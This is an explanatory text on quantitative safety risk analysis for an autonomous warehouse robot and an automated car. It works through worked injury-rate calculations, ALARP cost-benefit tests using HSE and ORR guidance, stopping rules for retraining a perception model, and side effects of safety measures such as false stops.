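A factor that explains little of the variance on its own can still be worth controlling. Suppose that a robot drives fast in half of its encounters, that glare affects 10% of them independently, and that the injury probability is 1% when both occur and zero otherwise. Speed alone then explains 5% of the variance, glare alone explains 47%, and their interaction explains the other 47%. An engineer who looked only at the first two figures might ignore speed, although driving slowly would eliminate the risk. Driving slowly only in glare would also eliminate it, with much less delay.

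Werling and colleagues use a visual global analysis for the vehicle stopped between two lanes, where the calculated risk was more than seven times the limit for the whole system. The car's own speed had the largest effect on the risk, because at high speed the sensors detected the stopped vehicle later and the car needed longer to stop. More accurate steering and braking would have reduced the risk only slightly.

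Each sensor waits briefly to confirm an object before requesting the brakes. The engineers decided against removing this delay because that would have caused more false braking, and against lowering the system's top speed because the system would then have been available too rarely. Fleet data then showed that vehicles stop between lanes when the next lane is congested. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, and used local sensitivity analysis to choose the maximum difference. Werling and colleagues report that this brought the risk within the overall limit, but they do not give the new injury rate.

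A large percentage reduction in risk can be worth little if the risk is already small. Reducing the risk of a scenario that causes 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour by 90% prevents 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ injuries per hour. A 10% reduction for a scenario that causes 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour prevents 10⁻⁸, about eleven times as many.

### A better system or more data

A calculated risk can be too high because the system fails too often or because the engineers know too little about it. Suppose a detector may miss at most 0.1% of people. If it has missed none of 1,000, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.3%, so it has not been shown to meet the limit, but more tests may show that it does. If it has missed 40 of 20,000, its estimated miss rate is 0.2%, and at 95% confidence the true rate is above 0.15%, so more tests would only confirm that it misses too many people.

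The remedies also differ in how much work they require. According to Werling and colleagues, a design change usually starts a new development cycle, while new data require only another round of statistical validation. They recommend finding out which cautious assumptions raise the estimated risk the most and replacing those with measurements. Cautious assumptions that hardly affect the result can stay, because they keep the model simple.

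Some cases need both. In the robot's fault tree, the event that dust blinds both sensors has an RRW of 6, but its probability may be a guess, so it is the first number to check. Measuring it could show that the problem is negligible, or that the company should buy a different scanner.

### Comparing options for one robot

The figures in this example are invented. A robot works in a hall that people seldom enter, so it has to stop for someone only once in 100 hours. Its model misses one person in 1,000, one miss in ten leads to a collision, and half of the collisions cause injury:

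10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour

The target is 10⁻⁷, so the company has to reduce the risk by a factor of five. Importance measures do not help here, because the risk is a simple product and would be zero if any factor were zero. A 50% cut in any factor halves the risk. The company therefore has to ask how far it can reduce each one:

| Option | Injuries per hour | Meets the target? |
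|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Retrain the model, halving its misses | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Close the busiest aisle to people, removing 60% of encounters | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Drive more slowly, reducing the probability of injury in a collision to 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Only just |
| Add a scanner that misses 5% of people, independently of the model | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| Same scanner, but it also misses 10% of the model's misses for a shared reason | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
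| Same scanner, with 20% shared misses | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | No |

The scanner can be the best single option or an inadequate one, depending on how often the same condition defeats both sensors. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, give the general rule. The probability that A and B both fail is P(A) × P(B if A fails), which can be much larger than P(A) × P(B). If a fraction s of the model's misses have a cause that also blinds the scanner, the scanner overlooks this fraction of them:

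s + (1 − s) × 0.05

To meet the target, the scanner may overlook at most 20% of the people the model misses, so s must be below about 16%.

The company can measure this before buying scanners for the whole fleet by collecting cases in which the model missed a person and checking how many of those people the scanner detected. If the scanner detects 14 out of 14, the company can be 95% confident that it overlooks fewer than 20% of the people the model misses. But collecting 14 misses would take about 14,000 encounters, or 1.4 million operating hours in this hall. The company would have to use recordings from busier sites or stage the encounters, and the staged ones would have to include the dust and glare that might blind both sensors. Even a scanner whose misses are independent of the model's has only a 49% chance of detecting all 14, so the company should plan for a larger sample.

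Combining options can make the decision less dependent on s. If the company closes the aisle and adds the scanner, it meets the target as long as s is below about 47%. Closing the aisle and retraining the model, without adding a scanner, would bring the risk to exactly 10⁻⁷, which would leave no margin for error in any of the estimates.

### Weighing costs against benefits

Meeting the target may not be enough, because under ALARP the company must also take every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company can leave out a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". The courts have not fixed this factor, and HSE has no formula for it. As a starting point, HSE's nuclear inspectors used figures from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor:

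- up to 3 for risks to workers
- 2 for low risks to the public
- 10 for high risks to the public

The resulting sums can be surprisingly small. HSE's checklist considers a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 in 2003 values. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably spend about £93,000.

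For the robot, suppose that the company runs 50 of them for 4,000 hours a year over ten years. Without any change, it can expect one injury in these 2 million hours. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society at £2,264,000 for a fatal injury and £45,600 for one that causes at least seven days' absence. If one injury in 20 is fatal and the others cause long absences, the average is about £157,000. With invented costs for each option, the comparison is:

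| Option | Injuries avoided in ten years | Value | Cost | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | 0.50 | £78,000 | £150,000 | 1.9 |
| Close the aisle | 0.60 | £94,000 | £270,000 | 2.9 |
| Drive more slowly | 0.80 | £125,000 | £600,000 | 4.8 |
| Add the scanner (10% shared misses) | 0.86 | £134,000 | £280,000 | 2.1 |

With a factor of 3, only driving more slowly appears grossly disproportionate. But each ratio holds only if the company adopts that measure alone. Once the robots have scanners, halving the model's misses avoids only about 0.07 injuries, worth £11,000, and retraining costs 13 times that amount. The company should therefore recalculate the ratios after each measure it adopts.

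The scanner's £280,000 cost consists of £200,000 for the equipment and £80,000 for stops caused by false alarms, since HSE allows companies to count continuing production losses. The £80,000 assumes one false alarm every 50 hours, at £2 per stop. With one every five hours, the stops would cost £800,000, bringing the total to £1 million, more than seven times the value of the injuries avoided.

The decision to reject lower speed could also easily change. HSE says that inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and that a ratio above the disproportion factor by less than this is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. Here the ratio is 4.8, only 1.6 times the disproportion factor. Discounting the yearly costs at 3.5% and the yearly safety benefits at 1.5%, as HSE suggests, reduces the ratio to 4.3.

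The value assigned to an injury matters more. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), guidance from the rail regulator, values a major injury at a tenth of a death, while HSE's figure for a long absence is a fiftieth of a death. If the robot's non-fatal injuries were major and the company used ORR's value, the ratio for driving more slowly would fall to 2.3, and the measure would no longer be grossly disproportionate.

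ORR considers it irrelevant whether a company can afford a measure. It also requires the comparison for each piece of equipment, so a company cannot reject a £4,000 scanner because it needs 50 of them. A company also cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice without an equally effective alternative. The nuclear regulator, ONR, treats the test as mainly qualitative and reduces it to asking what more the company could do and why it should not do it.

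### When to stop improving the model

The company makes one decision about a scanner, whereas developers can always collect more images for a model, try another architecture or train it again, and no standard can specify how many attempts are enough.

The proposal to combine ALARP with a fixed limit therefore includes stopping rules based on results. As developers build a model, they track how much each kind of quality work improves it and stop when further work no longer brings a reasonable improvement. For example, a random search for better training settings continues only while it produces noticeably better models. The final test serves only to check whether the model meets the fixed limit, and developers must not use its data to decide what to improve or when to stop.

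A disproportion factor can turn "reasonable" into a number. In the robot example without a scanner, avoiding the one expected injury justifies spending about £470,000, three times its value. If a round of retraining costs £30,000, it must therefore remove at least 6% of the original misses. Suppose that three rounds in succession each remove a smaller share of the misses that remain:

| Round | Share of remaining misses removed | Share of original misses removed |
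|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 4.8% |

The developer stops after the second round because the third is not worth its cost. If the robots already had scanners with 10% shared misses, even the first round would not be worth its cost.

Developers may be unable to tell when improvement has stopped. In 10,000 validation encounters, the original model would miss about 10 people, and after three successive rounds of improvement it would miss about 6, 5 and then 4. Chance alone easily produces a difference of one miss, so the developers could misjudge whether either of the last two rounds helped. They need either a much larger validation set or one with many difficult encounters, where misses are common enough to compare.

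A stopping rule applies only to the technique the developers have been using. If adding more images no longer helps, a different camera still might. Under ALARP, the company has to consider such alternatives, and reconsider them as technology improves.

### Side effects of safety measures

A measure that prevents a rare accident can disturb the system every day. The robot has to stop for someone once in 100 hours, but it checks for people continuously. If the scanner causes one false stop every 50 hours, two out of three stops are false. If it causes one every five hours, about 95% of stops are false.

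Staff who keep finding the robot stopped for no reason may switch the scanner off. With 10% shared misses, the robot causes 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour when the scanner is on and 5 × 10⁻⁷ when it is off. If the scanner is off for more than about 6% of the time, the average rate exceeds the target. Werling and colleagues similarly argue that customers often accept a large gain in car safety with little loss of satisfaction, but that an automated system improves road safety only if people use it. The company should therefore set limits on both false stops and misses, and record how often staff bypass the scanner.

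False alarms can be dangerous in themselves. ONR expects nuclear operators to consider the new risks created when a safety measure activates unnecessarily. A robot that brakes sharply may drop its load, and a chemical plant that shuts down on a false alarm must be started up again, which is one of the most dangerous phases of its operation.

Changes to the operating conditions have side effects too:

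- **Closing an aisle** sends people through other aisles. If the closed aisle was well lit and the others are not, the model will miss a larger share of the people who remain.
- **Driving more slowly** may require more robots for the same work. If the company needs 50% more robot-hours, the rate per hour still just meets the target, but the hall has 50% more injuries than the calculation predicted.

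The company may also want to reverse an earlier measure, for instance by reopening the aisle once the robots have scanners. ORR usually accepts the removal of a safety measure only if circumstances or the understanding of the hazard have changed, or if keeping it is clearly grossly disproportionate. A new scanner could count as a change in circumstances, but reopening the aisle would raise the risk from 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

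Retraining can undermine earlier evidence, since the old model's record supports the new one only if there are grounds to believe the new one is no worse. For a robot with a scanner, the company must also measure the shared misses again. Suppose the model misses one person in 1,000 and 20% of these misses are shared, so the robot causes 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. Retraining halves the misses, but only by removing ones the scanner could already have caught. The shared misses then make up 40% of the total, and the risk falls by only a tenth, to 1.08 × 10⁻⁷, which is still above the target.

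If the developers instead collect images of people in dust and glare and halve only the shared misses, the model's total miss rate falls by just 10%. But the injury rate falls to 7 × 10⁻⁸, and the robot meets its target.
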